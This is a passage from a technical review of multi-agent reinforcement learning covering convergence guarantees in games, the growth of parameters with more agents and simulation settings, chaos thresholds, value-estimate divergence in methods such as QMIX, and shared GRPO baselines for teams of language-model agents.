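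Fiegel and colleagues match this limit, up to logarithms, with a penalised algorithm. After T rounds, its distance from the softened equilibrium is of order $1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$, and the bias is of order η. Setting η to about $T^{-1/4}$ makes the two equal, but this again requires knowing T in advance. Lowering η like $t^{-1/4}$ would remove that requirement, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that the algorithm then converges. The difficulty arises when an equilibrium policy gives some action zero probability, because the softened equilibrium may then approach the original too slowly. They obtain a guarantee for every round by restarting with weaker penalties, but the agents must share a random number to coordinate the switch.

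Cai and colleagues avoid this coordination by estimating payoffs within their averaging scheme. Their rate, $T^{-1/5}$, is slightly slower but holds at every round with high probability.

### What carries over to other games

Most of these guarantees rely on the agents having exactly opposed interests, either in a two-player game or in a network where every pair plays a zero-sum game.

| Method | Guarantee for the current policies | Games |
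|---|---|---|
| Moving reference, each round solved exactly | Converges to a Nash equilibrium | Two-player zero-sum games, zero-sum networks and other monotone games |
| Playing the average, exact payoffs | Gap of order ln(d)/T | Two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum networks |
| Playing the average, bandit feedback | Gap of order $T^{-1/5}$ | Two-player zero-sum games and zero-sum networks |
| Penalty chosen for a known T, bandit feedback | Gap of order $T^{-1/4}$ at round T | Two-player zero-sum games |
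| BNN dynamics | Converges down to a noise floor | Two-player zero-sum games |

In a monotone game, the sum used earlier to define strict monotonicity can be zero but never positive. Optimistic methods also have guarantees in potential games, according to work that Fasoulakis and colleagues cite. The averaging scheme can run in any two-player game, but outside zero-sum games the average policies may not approach a Nash equilibrium.

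These methods can fail in Shapley's game, which is not zero-sum. If η falls gradually to zero, the cycling returns once η drops below 1/6, the threshold from the last section. With a moving reference, the agents settle within each round if η is above 1/6, but successive rounds approach the equilibrium only if η is also below 1/3. At η = 1, a small deviation grows by about 13% each round, so a stronger penalty makes the method fail here. Extragradient steps move away from this equilibrium at every step size.

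Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The system averaged 24.65 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi and beat the best earlier program in dou dizhu. None of the guarantees in the table covers these games. In a cooperative game, a high score is good evidence that training worked, because the players share a goal. In dou dizhu, beating known programs does not show how much a better opponent could win.

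## What grows when agents and simulation settings are added?

Most of the guarantees so far cover two agents. A simulated city or market may have hundreds, and its builders must also choose environmental constants, rewards and learning rates. In this section, parameter explosion means growth in the number of quantities to learn or set.

### Joint actions

Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 joint actions. A table with a value for every joint action in each of 1,000 states needs about 9.8 billion entries. If each agent keeps a table for its own actions only, the ten tables together have 50,000 entries. An eleventh agent makes the joint table five times larger, but a separate table for that agent adds only 5,000 entries.

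The separate tables save memory by averaging over what the other agents do, but this also makes them non-stationary, because their entries drift as the other agents learn. In a joint table, the immediate reward for a joint action stays the same throughout training, although the future part of its value still depends on every agent's policy.

Some methods for cooperative teams represent the team's value as a sum of one term per agent. Ten agents then need only 50,000 entries again, but a sum cannot represent the values in every task. Suppose a team of two earns 1 if both agents press a button and 0 otherwise. In any sum of individual terms, the values of "both press" and "neither presses" must add up to the same total as the values of the two cases where only one agent presses. In this task the first total is 1 and the second is 0, so no such sum can match the rewards. Later methods combine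 the terms in more flexible ways.

At the other extreme, a single controller can choose the actions of the whole team. With no other learners, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, but the controller must choose among all 9.8 million joint actions. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Geng, Pateria and colleagues, surveys these options and stresses that the number of agents is a poor guide to difficulty and that how strongly they depend on each other matters more.

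In a one-state game where each agent's reward may depend on everyone's action, the reward tables for ten agents with five actions each contain about 98 million values. If every pair of agents plays a separate two-player game and each agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards from those games, the tables need only 2,250 values. If the agents sit in a ring and play only with their two neighbours, they need only 500.

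### Simulation settings

The number of possible combinations of settings grows in the same way. Ten settings with five candidate values each again make 9,765,625 combinations. These settings might include the growth rate of a resource, the mix of agent types, the reward weights and the learning rate. Training five times on each combination would take about 49 million runs, or roughly 5,600 years on one machine at an hour per run. If ten types of agent each have their own learning rate, entropy bonus and two reward weights, there are 40 settings and, with five values each, about $10^{28}$ combinations.

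A simulation with fixed behavioural rules has just as many combinations, but each needs only one run, or several if the simulation is random. Learning agents need training for each combination first, and the settings affect which rules they end up following. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a collapsing environment, for example, the entropy bonus and the rewards determined whether agents could get stuck in low cooperation. Fixed-rule models can also have tipping points, but their agents follow the same rules on both sides.

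Varying one setting at a time from a baseline can miss the instability entirely, although it takes only 41 combinations. In the two-state version of Matching Pennies, starting from γ = 0.5 and an entropy bonus of η = 0.1, chaos appears only when γ is raised and the bonus is removed together. Raising γ alone leaves learning stable, and removing the bonus alone produces intricate but non-chaotic motion.

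When a simulation has several possible outcomes, repeated runs are needed to find them as well as to average out noise, because each run may settle on a different one. If 5% of runs end in collapse, five runs have a 77% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The mean over runs can also hide the different outcomes. If half the runs end in full cooperation and half in none, the mean is 50% cooperation, which no run produced.

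### Does learning become chaotic as players are added?

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied this question using randomly generated games in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Each game has p players with N actions each, and fixed payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ controls how the players' payoffs are related. They sum to zero at Γ = −1, are uncorrelated at Γ = 0 and are identical at Γ = p − 1.

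The players use a learning rule from behavioural economics that discounts old payoffs at rate α and responds to the remembered ones with intensity β. In continuous time, the rule becomes the damped equation from the section on entropy penalties, with η = α/β, so short memory has the same effect as a strong entropy bonus.

To find where learning settles, Sanders and colleagues borrowed a method from the physics of disordered materials. They averaged over all possible payoff tables in the limit of very many actions, which leaves an equation for one typical action probability driven by random noise. They then asked when a fixed point of that equation survives small disturbances. For uncorrelated payoffs, the answer is

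$$\eta>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where e is about 2.718. The same calculation gives the spread of the action probabilities at the threshold:

| Players | Threshold for η | Typical factor between an action's probability and an even share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 1.1 |

As players are added, they must forget faster for learning to remain stable, and the required rate rises without limit. Stable learning also becomes less and less useful. A hundred players settle only if they forget so fast that they choose almost at random.

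These thresholds depend on how the payoffs are scaled. Sanders and colleagues scale them so that an action's expected payoff against evenly mixing opponents has a standard deviation of 1 for any number of players. In a simulation with payoffs of fixed size, the opponents' random choices would average out, and the differences between actions would shrink as players joined. With ten actions per player and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.52 for two players and 0.03 for five. The differences that the players are trying to learn shrink even faster, so the lower threshold does not necessarily mean greater stability. A penalty that was modest for two players would outweigh those differences for five.

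In two-player zero-sum games, any positive η is enough to stabilise learning, but with three or more players Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a range of η even when the game was zero-sum (Γ = −1). Shapley's game helps show why the two-player result does not extend to larger games. Its two players cycle unless η is above 1/6. Adding a bystander who has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff turns it into a three-player zero-sum game, but the original two learn exactly as before.

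Simulations support the theory within narrow limits. The payoff table has $pN^p$ entries, or $10^{11}$ for ten players with ten actions each, so Sanders and colleagues could test their stability boundary only for two players with 50 actions, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4, which all give about 5,000 payoffs. The theory matched the simulations well for two players, but with five, learning settled at somewhat lower η than predicted, presumably because the theory assumes infinitely many actions and each player had only four. The boundary calculation also works only for Γ up to zero. When interests were aligned, weak damping led to many stable fixed points instead of chaos, and the region with many fixed points grew with the number of players. Some of those runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling.

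### Most games still have a reachable equilibrium

Agents can still reach an equilibrium in some large games by using the random search rule described earlier, in which every agent either switches to its best response or repeats its last action. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, extend that result to games with many actions. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and the agents can get from any other joint action to every pure equilibrium through a series of best responses by one agent at a time. In a connected game, the search rule always reaches a pure equilibrium eventually.

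Among two-player games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, nearly all are disconnected when there are many actions. As the number of actions grows, the disconnected share of such games approaches 1.3% with three players and 0.002% with four. Adding players makes disconnected games rarer because the search has more ways out of a cycle.

Sanders and colleagues study whether smooth learning reaches the same fixed point from every start, while Johnston and colleagues study whether a search that moves in jumps ever reaches a pure equilibrium. That search can take extremely long. For example, ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions and, if all rankings of outcomes are equally likely, one pure equilibrium on average. I therefore expect the pessimistic result from Sanders and colleagues to be more relevant to simulations with a limited training budget, although neither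 result covers games with states.

### Crowds that overreact

Extra agents can also destabilise a game in which everyone's learning should converge. Suppose N drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. This is a potential game. If every driver takes the first road with probability x, and z is the log-odds of x, a learning step of size α gives

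$$z\leftarrow z-\alpha N(2x-1)$$

Near an even split, each step multiplies z by 1 − αN/2, so learning is stable only if αN is below 4. At α = 0.1, 30 drivers settle. With 100 drivers and all other settings unchanged, the share on the first road eventually jumps between 0.7% and 99.3%, and the average delay is almost twice what it would be at an even split.

The remedy here is a smaller step rather than an entropy bonus. Each correction is already too large, and the bonus adds to it, so the condition becomes α(N/2 + η) < 2.

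*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that such games can become chaotic in the limit of a very large population, under projected gradient descent and a related rule. If the delay grows like the p-th power of the traffic, the average delay can reach $2^p$ times the optimum. In the two-road example, the factor is $2^p$ because everyone crowds onto one road, which then carries twice its ideal traffic. Convergence proofs avoid the problem by dividing the learning rate by the largest possible congestion, but Piliouras and colleagues point out that agents in a large population then barely respond to the delays they experience.

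### Neighbours matter more than numbers

For cycling and chaos, a stronger penalty does help. The bound from Hussain and colleagues that guarantees convergence in any one-shot game, mentioned earlier, is as follows for N agents:

$$\eta>\delta(N-1)$$

Here δ is the largest change that one other agent can make to the reward for any of an agent's actions by switching its own action. If each pair of agents plays a game with payoffs between −1 and 1, δ is at most 2. Ten agents are then certain to converge if η is above 18, and 100 agents if η is above 198.

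This certainty sharply limits how reliably agents can choose the better action. With pairwise payoffs in that range, two actions can differ in value by at most 2(N − 1), so above the threshold an agent with two actions plays the better one with probability at most 0.73. In 35 randomly generated games, Hussain and colleagues found that the agents' combined reward tended to fall as η rose, though not in every game.

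The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it treats every agent as if it interacted with all the others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace N − 1 with the number of neighbours an agent has in a network. If every link carries the same two-player game, with payoff matrices A and B, they obtain a tighter condition:

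$$\eta>\tfrac12\,\|A+B^\top\|\,\rho$$

The first factor measures how far the two agents' interests coincide, and is zero if each link is a zero-sum game. The second factor, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that shows which agents are linked.

| Network | Most neighbours | ρ with 15 agents | ρ with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star (all linked to one hub) | N − 1 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
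| Fully connected | N − 1 | 14 | 99 |

A simple game shows what ρ does. Let each agent earn 1 for every neighbour whose action matches its own and lose 1 for every neighbour whose action differs. Near an even split, agent i's log-odds follow

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i}z_j-\eta z_i$$

so the even split is stable exactly when η is above ρ. That is 2 in a ring of any size and N − 1 in a fully connected network. The general condition gives twice these values, so it is reasonably tight here.

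But this game also shows that securing the guarantee can reduce what agents earn. Fifteen fully connected agents with a small η soon all choose the same action, and each earns 14 per round. With η above 14, they have a unique equilibrium, in which they play at random and earn nothing on average. The conditions rule out multiple equilibria as well as cycles, and in cooperative tasks this may remove all the good equilibria.

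Simulations of Q-learning fit the overall pattern. In a network version of Shapley's game, Hussain and colleagues found that the smallest stabilising η stayed flat as they added agents to a ring, but rose in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected network. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) simulated 50 agents playing a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors. An η of about 0.3 was enough to stabilise learning in a ring, while the fully connected agents needed a much larger one.

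Hussain and Belardinelli also repeated the random-payoff calculation for networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, $N_0$. The resulting stability condition does not depend on the total number of agents. For uncorrelated payoffs, it is $\eta>\sqrt{eN_0}$, the same formula that Sanders and colleagues found, but with the number of neighbours replacing the number of opponents. In typical games the threshold therefore grows with the square root of the number of neighbours, much more slowly than the worst-case guarantee. Their experiments can't distinguish chaos from slow convergence, because they labelled any run that had not settled or become periodic after 75,000 steps as non-convergent.

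Real networks are rarely so regular, and *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) studies random ones, in which each pair of agents is linked with a fixed probability. When that probability was 0.05, all 50 runs of the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant settled at some η below 2, even with more than 150 agents. When it was 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25. The relevant difference is the number of neighbours per agent, which averaged about 7 in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one.

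If the probability of a link between two agents stays fixed, each agent gains neighbours as the network grows, so the network does not stay sparse. At a probability of 0.05, a thousand agents would have about 50 neighbours each. If designers lower the probability to keep the average number of neighbours constant, the remaining terms in Leonte and colleagues' bound grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of agents.

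All these network results are for games without states. Extending them to Markov games is a large step, because agents with no direct contact can still be fully connected through the environment. For example, a hundred fishing boats that never meet still share one stock, so each boat's catch affects the future rewards of all the others.

Where a network does limit the interactions, designers can set η below the guaranteed value. Hussain and colleagues start at that value and repeatedly lower η for whichever agent has the most to gain by changing its policy. When learning no longer settles, they keep the last stable result. At a softened equilibrium, an agent with two actions can gain at most about 0.28η by changing its policy, so each reduction lowers that limit. In 500 random ring games with 15 agents, the procedure generally brought the policies closer to a Nash equilibrium. It needs a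 central observer who can see all the agents and test whether they have settled.

### One policy for many agents

Parameter sharing reduces the number of weights to be learned by having all agents use the same neural network, which is trained on every agent's experience. In a benchmark where five agents look for food and avoid poison, each agent receives 122 numbers as input and outputs two. A network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units then has about 170,000 weights. Five separate networks would have about 850,000 in total, and a hundred would have about 17 million, while a shared network stays at about 170,000.

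Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that parameter sharing also reduces non-stationarity, because no agent's knowledge of the others' policies is out of date. Their mathematical model represents an agent's knowledge as a single number that grows with learning and decays when other agents change. In this model, convergence slows drastically when information passes slowly between agents, and sharing corresponds to the fastest possible transfer. The model assumes that sharing speeds up transfer in this way, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

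The experiments are better evidence. On three cooperative benchmarks, shared policies did better than separate policies with a common value network, which did better than fully independent learning. Terry and colleagues tested eleven algorithms both with and without sharing, so the comparison between shared and fully independent policies is fair, but they tested only one algorithm that combined separate policies with a common value network. Their headline figure of up to 720% more reward compares a newer algorithm with an older one, both using sharing, so it doesn't measure the effect of sharing.

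Identical policies limit agents that need to act differently. If two agents earn a reward only by choosing different actions, and each independently plays the first action with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The usual fix is to add a label to each agent's input, so a shared network can learn a different response for each label. For agents with different sensors or actions, Terry and colleagues pad the inputs and outputs to the largest size and ignore the surplus. They prove that a shared network with labels and padding can represent the policies that different agents need, but not that training will find them.

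Terry and colleagues limit their method to agents that cooperate. When agents' interests conflict, sharing a policy turns training into self-play, and the cycling remains. For example, a single policy that learns Rock-Paper-Scissors against itself still circles the equilibrium.

### Simulating only the neighbourhood

In a grid of 100 traffic junctions with an agent at each, the rest of the grid affects an agent only through the cars that arrive on its junction's four incoming roads. A local simulator can therefore simulate one junction in detail and replace the rest of the grid with a learned model that predicts arrivals from what has recently happened at the junction. All 100 local simulators can run in parallel, and the full simulation has to run only occasionally, to collect fresh data for the predictors.

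This works if the outside world affects each region through a few variables and the local history is enough to predict them. Both assumptions may fail when an accident across town reroutes half the traffic.

The predictors also go out of date as the other agents learn. Between refreshes, each agent faces a fixed environment, which restores the conditions for single-agent learning but may make joint learning less stable. Suppose two agents learn Matching Pennies, each against a frozen model of the other, with step size α and K steps between refreshes. Near the equilibrium, each round amounts to one joint step of size αK. With α = 0.01, 100 ordinary steps increase the distance from equilibrium by 0.5%, compared with 5% when the models are refreshed every 10 steps and 41% when they are refreshed only after all 100.

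If each agent trains to completion between refreshes, the method becomes a sequence of simultaneous best responses. These converge when the agents are weakly coupled, but agents that overreact to each other can cycle like the four firms in the simulated market, which alternated forever between two joint policies.

### Replacing the crowd with its average

If the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each action matters. When each of 100 agents has five actions, any one agent faces $5^{99}$ possible joint actions by the others, but only about 4.4 million possible combinations of these counts. The mean-field approximation goes further and treats the population as infinite. It describes the crowd by the share of agents choosing each action, which takes only four numbers because the five shares add up to 1. In a game with states, the description also includes the share of agents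 in each state.

A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a crowd where the policy is a best response to the crowd, and the crowd results from every agent following the policy. The natural way to look for one is to guess a crowd, compute the best policy against it, work out the crowd that this policy produces, and repeat.

This procedure often fails because best responses jump. On the two identical roads, if 51% of drivers use the first road, the best response is for everyone to take the second, and in the next round everyone goes back. As in Matching Pennies, an entropy bonus smooths the jump. Measure delay by the share of drivers on the road, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The share on the first road then changes from x to

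$$x'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((2x-1)/\eta\big)}$$

This curve is never steeper than 1/(2η), so the procedure is a contraction when η is above 0.5. But a penalty this strong can shift the equilibrium. If the second road is twice as sensitive to traffic, two thirds of the drivers take the first road at the exact equilibrium. The procedure is now a contraction from every starting point only when η is above 0.75, and at η = 0.75 only 58% of drivers take the first road. A builder who wants the exact equilibrium can instead move a shrinking fraction of the drivers in each round, which works in this example because a road always becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded.

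An infinite-population model also leaves out effects that depend on population size. When 100 drivers each choose between two roads by flipping a fair coin, the share on one road typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. In the commons model described earlier, such fluctuations eventually drove even a population of 10,000 to a boundary. Learning can still be unstable in the infinite-population limit, where Piliouras and colleagues prove that chaos occurs.

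Graphon games can model agents that differ in their connections. They keep the infinite population but specify how strongly each type of agent interacts with every other type. According to Leonte and colleagues, learning algorithms for these games mostly have guarantees for the average of the policies over time, not for the current policies.

### Fitting the settings without trying them all

Calibration means choosing settings that make the simulation reproduce real data, such as observed traffic flows or price movements. Nobody can train agents for all 9.8 million combinations of settings, so builders often fit a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly predicts the simulation's output from its settings. A quadratic surrogate for ten settings has 66 coefficients, so a few hundred training runs may be enough to fit it. The builders then use the surrogate to find promising settings and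 check those in the full simulation.

A surrogate of this kind assumes that the output changes smoothly between the tested settings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a collapsing environment, agents that start out defecting switch to almost full cooperation once η passes about 0.9. A smooth curve through the runs on either side would predict intermediate levels of cooperation that no run produces, and calibration could pick the settings where these false predictions occur. It is safer to sort the runs by outcome, then model the probability of each outcome and fit a separate surrogate to each group.

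Another approach calibrates the settings while the agents learn. Each agent receives the settings as input, so a single network learns how to behave across a range of them. The calibrator can then try new settings without retraining the agents from scratch. This assumes that the network generalises to settings that were rare in training, and that the calibrator changes the settings slowly enough for the policies to adapt. Otherwise the calibrator acts as another learner, changing the environment while the agents are still adapting to it.

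Multiple equilibria cause a further problem for joint calibration. A single network represents one joint policy for given settings, and which one it learns may depend on the order in which the settings appeared during training. A fisheries model calibrated in this way might match the historical catch and show a stable stock, even though a second training run with the same settings would have ended with the stock collapsing.

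## Why do value estimates and gradients sometimes grow without bound?

Parameter explosion can also mean that learned quantities grow in size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Yet value estimates in deep reinforcement learning sometimes pass a million. These estimates are errors, unlike the infinite costs of a destabilised linear quadratic game, which are the true costs.

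### Two states and one weight

The simplest case comes from work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in 1997, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use as their starting point. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero as well. The learner represents both values with a single weight, V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w. When it updates state 1, it moves w towards the discounted estimate for state 2:

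$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(2\gamma w-w)=\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]w$$

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates. The estimate never reaches its target, because raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by 1.8.

Updates to state 2 can prevent this. Suppose state 2 repeats with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends the episode. The average target for state 2 is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 2w = 1.71w, which is below its estimate of 2w, so each update to state 2 shrinks w by about 6%. An agent that learns only from its current experience updates state 2 about twenty times for every visit to state 1, and w goes to zero. If the agent instead updates both states equally often, w grows by 1.7% per pair of updates and doubles every 40 pairs.

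Divergence here needs three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping means learning from one's own estimates. If the learner used actual returns, the target would be zero and w would shrink.
- Function approximation makes states share parameters. If each state had its own table entry, raising V(1) would not raise V(2).
- Off-policy data come from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating, so some states get too few corrections.

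The values here are linear in w, so unbounded growth does not require a neural network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that with neural networks, two of the three ingredients may be enough to cause it.

Deep Q-learning combines all three. It trains a network on a replay memory of past transitions and takes its targets from a target network, a copy that it refreshes only occasionally. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replay memory and target network made the method stable enough in practice but did not remove the underlying instability. In the two-state example, refreshing the copy every 100 updates limits w's growth over those updates to 1.8-fold, compared with 2,200-fold without a target network, but w still reaches about 360 after a thousand updates.

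Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens by training variants of deep Q-learning on 57 single-agent Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded the possible maximum of 100 in 61% of runs. Many passed a million, but they usually came back down and no run produced an invalid number, so unbounded growth was uncommon. Target networks made these overestimates much rarer. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, larger networks made them more common.

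### Old data about other agents

A single agent can reuse an old transition because the environment still responds to the same action in the same way. When other agents are learning too, a stored reward also depends on what they did at the time. In the opening example, Column's shift from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the average payoff of Row's first action from −0.5 to 0.5. If 80% of Row's memory predates the shift, the average payoff in that memory is −0.3, so Row learns to avoid its better action.

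Old data can worsen cycling even when every value stays small. If both agents respond to payoffs that are on average D time units old, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium of Matching Pennies change from ±i to roughly D ± i, for small D. With a step size of 0.01 and a memory of the last 20 learning steps, D is about 0.1. A small deviation then nearly doubles with each cycle, compared with 3% growth without the memory. An entropy bonus would have to exceed about 0.1 to cancel this effect.

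One remedy is to shorten the memory. In a single-agent analysis, *Policy as Data* (2026) describes how a short memory makes estimates noisier, while a long one biases them towards older policies. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed two ways to keep a longer memory.

The first stores the probability of the other agents' actions along with each transition. When the learner reuses the transition, it weights the error by

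$$\frac{\pi^{\text{now}}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi^{\text{then}}_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)}$$

In the example, rounds where Column played its first action get a weight of 3, and the others get 1/3. The weighted average for Row's first action in the old data is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is correct. But the weights multiply across agents. If ten other agents have each tripled the probability of the action they took, one transition gets a weight of 59,049 and dominates the average. The correction is also only approximate when agents cannot see the full state.

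The second method gives the value network an extra input, a "fingerprint" of a few numbers that indicate when in training the transition occurred. The network can then learn different values for different periods instead of averaging over them. In tests on combat between small groups of StarCraft units, Foerster and colleagues found that both methods made replay usable with several learners. Both still appear as remedies for outdated data in *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (2025), which covers drone networks.

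### A maximum over many noisy values

Q-learning's target contains the maximum of several estimated values. That maximum is too high on average, because it tends to select actions whose errors are positive. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, illustrate how this worsens with more agents. Suppose n agents have K actions each, and the estimate for every joint action is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The largest expected value is 1/2, but the expected maximum of the estimates is

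$$\frac{K^n}{K^n+1}$$

With five actions, that is 0.83 for one agent, 0.96 for two and 0.992 for three.

This example assumes a separate estimate for each joint action. Methods that build the joint value from individual ones maximise each agent's value separately, so the errors add up across agents instead. If an agent has m equally good actions and each estimate has an independent error between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For ten agents with five actions each, a simple sum of the individual values is then too high by 6.7ε. Bootstrapping passes this error from state to state. If every target adds the same error, the total approaches about 660ε at γ = 0.99 but remains finite.

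In QMIX, a popular method for cooperative teams, the error can keep growing. QMIX computes the joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from the agents' individual values $Q_i$ with a mixing network whose weights depend on the state. The slopes $\partial Q_{\text{tot}}/\partial Q_i$ cannot be negative, so the team finds its best joint action by letting each agent pick its own best action. But the slopes can become arbitrarily large, which magnifies any errors in the individual values.

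Pan and colleagues observed this in a pursuit game in which three slow predators have to surround a faster prey. QMIX's value estimates grew without bound and performance collapsed. Both the individual values and the slopes had been rising. The researchers then tried to limit each of them:

- Taking the lower of two estimates for each agent, a standard single-agent remedy, slowed the growth of the individual values. The slopes kept rising, and so did the joint value.
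- Penalising the squared slopes held them down early in training, but the individual values grew more instead.
- Combining the two methods also failed.

What worked was a penalty on the joint value itself. A penalty that pulls it towards zero would bias the estimates, so they pulled it towards R, the discounted reward that the team actually received from that point on:

$$\text{loss}=(y-Q_{\text{tot}})^2+c\,(Q_{\text{tot}}-R)^2$$

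Here y is the usual target, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the penalty is equivalent to replacing y with (y + cR)/(1 + c) and using a larger learning rate. The learner still bootstraps, but gives its own estimates less weight. In the two-state example, where R is zero and y is 1.8w, w shrinks if c is above 0.8. When Pan and colleagues calculated R from the rewards of only the next few steps plus an estimated value, the explosion returned.

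They also replaced the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that favours actions with high values. Computing it over all joint actions would be too slow for large teams, so they used only those that differ from the best joint action in at most one agent's choice. For ten agents with five actions each, that leaves 41 joint actions out of 9.8 million. The combined method did best in three of four small simulated tasks and matched the best methods in the fourth. It also beat QMIX on all four StarCraft maps in the main comparison. However, c needed tuning, because values that were too small did not prevent the collapse and values that were too large slowed learning. R also comes from the policies the agents followed when they collected the data, so a strong penalty makes the stale-data problem worse.

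### More recent work on mixing networks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, calculate how the slopes amplify an error within a single update. Suppose the joint value is correct but its target is too high by Δy. After one gradient step of size α on the individual values, the joint value is too high by about

$$2\alpha\,\Delta y\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\right)^2$$

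With ten agents and α = 0.01, the estimate rises by 0.2Δy if every slope is 1. If every slope is 3, it rises by 1.8Δy and overshoots even the inflated target.

Yang and colleagues lower the targets by taking the minimum over several networks, for both the individual values and the joint value. They also penalise the weights and biases of the mixing network, which the slopes depend on. They report that this stabilised learning in pursuit-type tasks and in a noisy version of StarCraft. Pan and colleagues found that a similar combination failed, so the success may depend on details such as penalising the mixing network's weights instead of its slopes.

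Overestimation from the maximum only partly explains the growth. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reaches this conclusion for single agents, and attributes instability to an interaction between biased targets, noisy regression and imbalances in how the parameters change. An experiment in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* supports the same conclusion for teams. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) trained agents on a fixed set of expert demonstrations, which ruled out exploration and a changing replay memory as causes. Their targets used actions sampled from the current policies instead of a maximum. Value estimates stayed bounded with separate value networks and with a simple sum of individual values, but the joint value grew exponentially with a mixing network.

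Lee and colleagues argue that errors grow when γ‖J‖ > 1, where ‖J‖ is the most that the mixing network can magnify a small change in the individual values. Larger values then produce larger policy gradients, which feed back into the values. They therefore subtract the average joint value in each batch from both the estimates and the targets, and divide by the values' average absolute deviation σ. The learning rule treats both statistics as constants, so the normalised loss is the original one divided by σ²:

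$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(Q_{\text{tot}}-y)^2$$

The correct values still minimise this loss. In the experiments, the estimates stayed bounded and the agents performed about as well as the demonstrations. Normalising only the policy update did not stop the values from rising slowly.

Lee and colleagues' linear analysis doesn't support their conclusion that normalisation makes the errors shrink again. Dividing the loss by σ² shortens each update without changing its direction, so an error that was growing still grows, only more slowly. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is, but they cover only benchmarks in which the agents are fairly weakly coupled, as the researchers acknowledge.

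### One reward baseline for a whole team

Gradients can also spike in methods that don't learn values. One example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model makes N attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward $R_i$, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

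$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes the outputs in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents with different roles, in which every agent's outputs receive the same $A_i$. This is a problem because some agents act more often than others, and may act most often when an attempt is going wrong.

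Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over agent k's own actions, so that an attempt in which it acts nine times counts nine times. Compared with using agent k's own statistics, the shared baseline multiplies its average squared gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

plus a correction that Feng and colleagues expect to be small.

Suppose 9 of 10 attempts succeed, so μ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.09. Agent k is a search agent that acts once in each success and nine times in the failure, when the team keeps looking for missing information. Half of its 18 actions belong to the failed attempt, so $\mu_k=0.5$ and $\sigma_k^2=0.25$. The factor is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. Each action in a success gets an advantage of 0.33, and each action in the failure gets −3. Training therefore pushes the agent strongly away from searching, although it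 may have searched more only because the question was hard.

Using $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for agent k remedies this. In the example, the advantages become 1 and −1, and the factor falls to 1.

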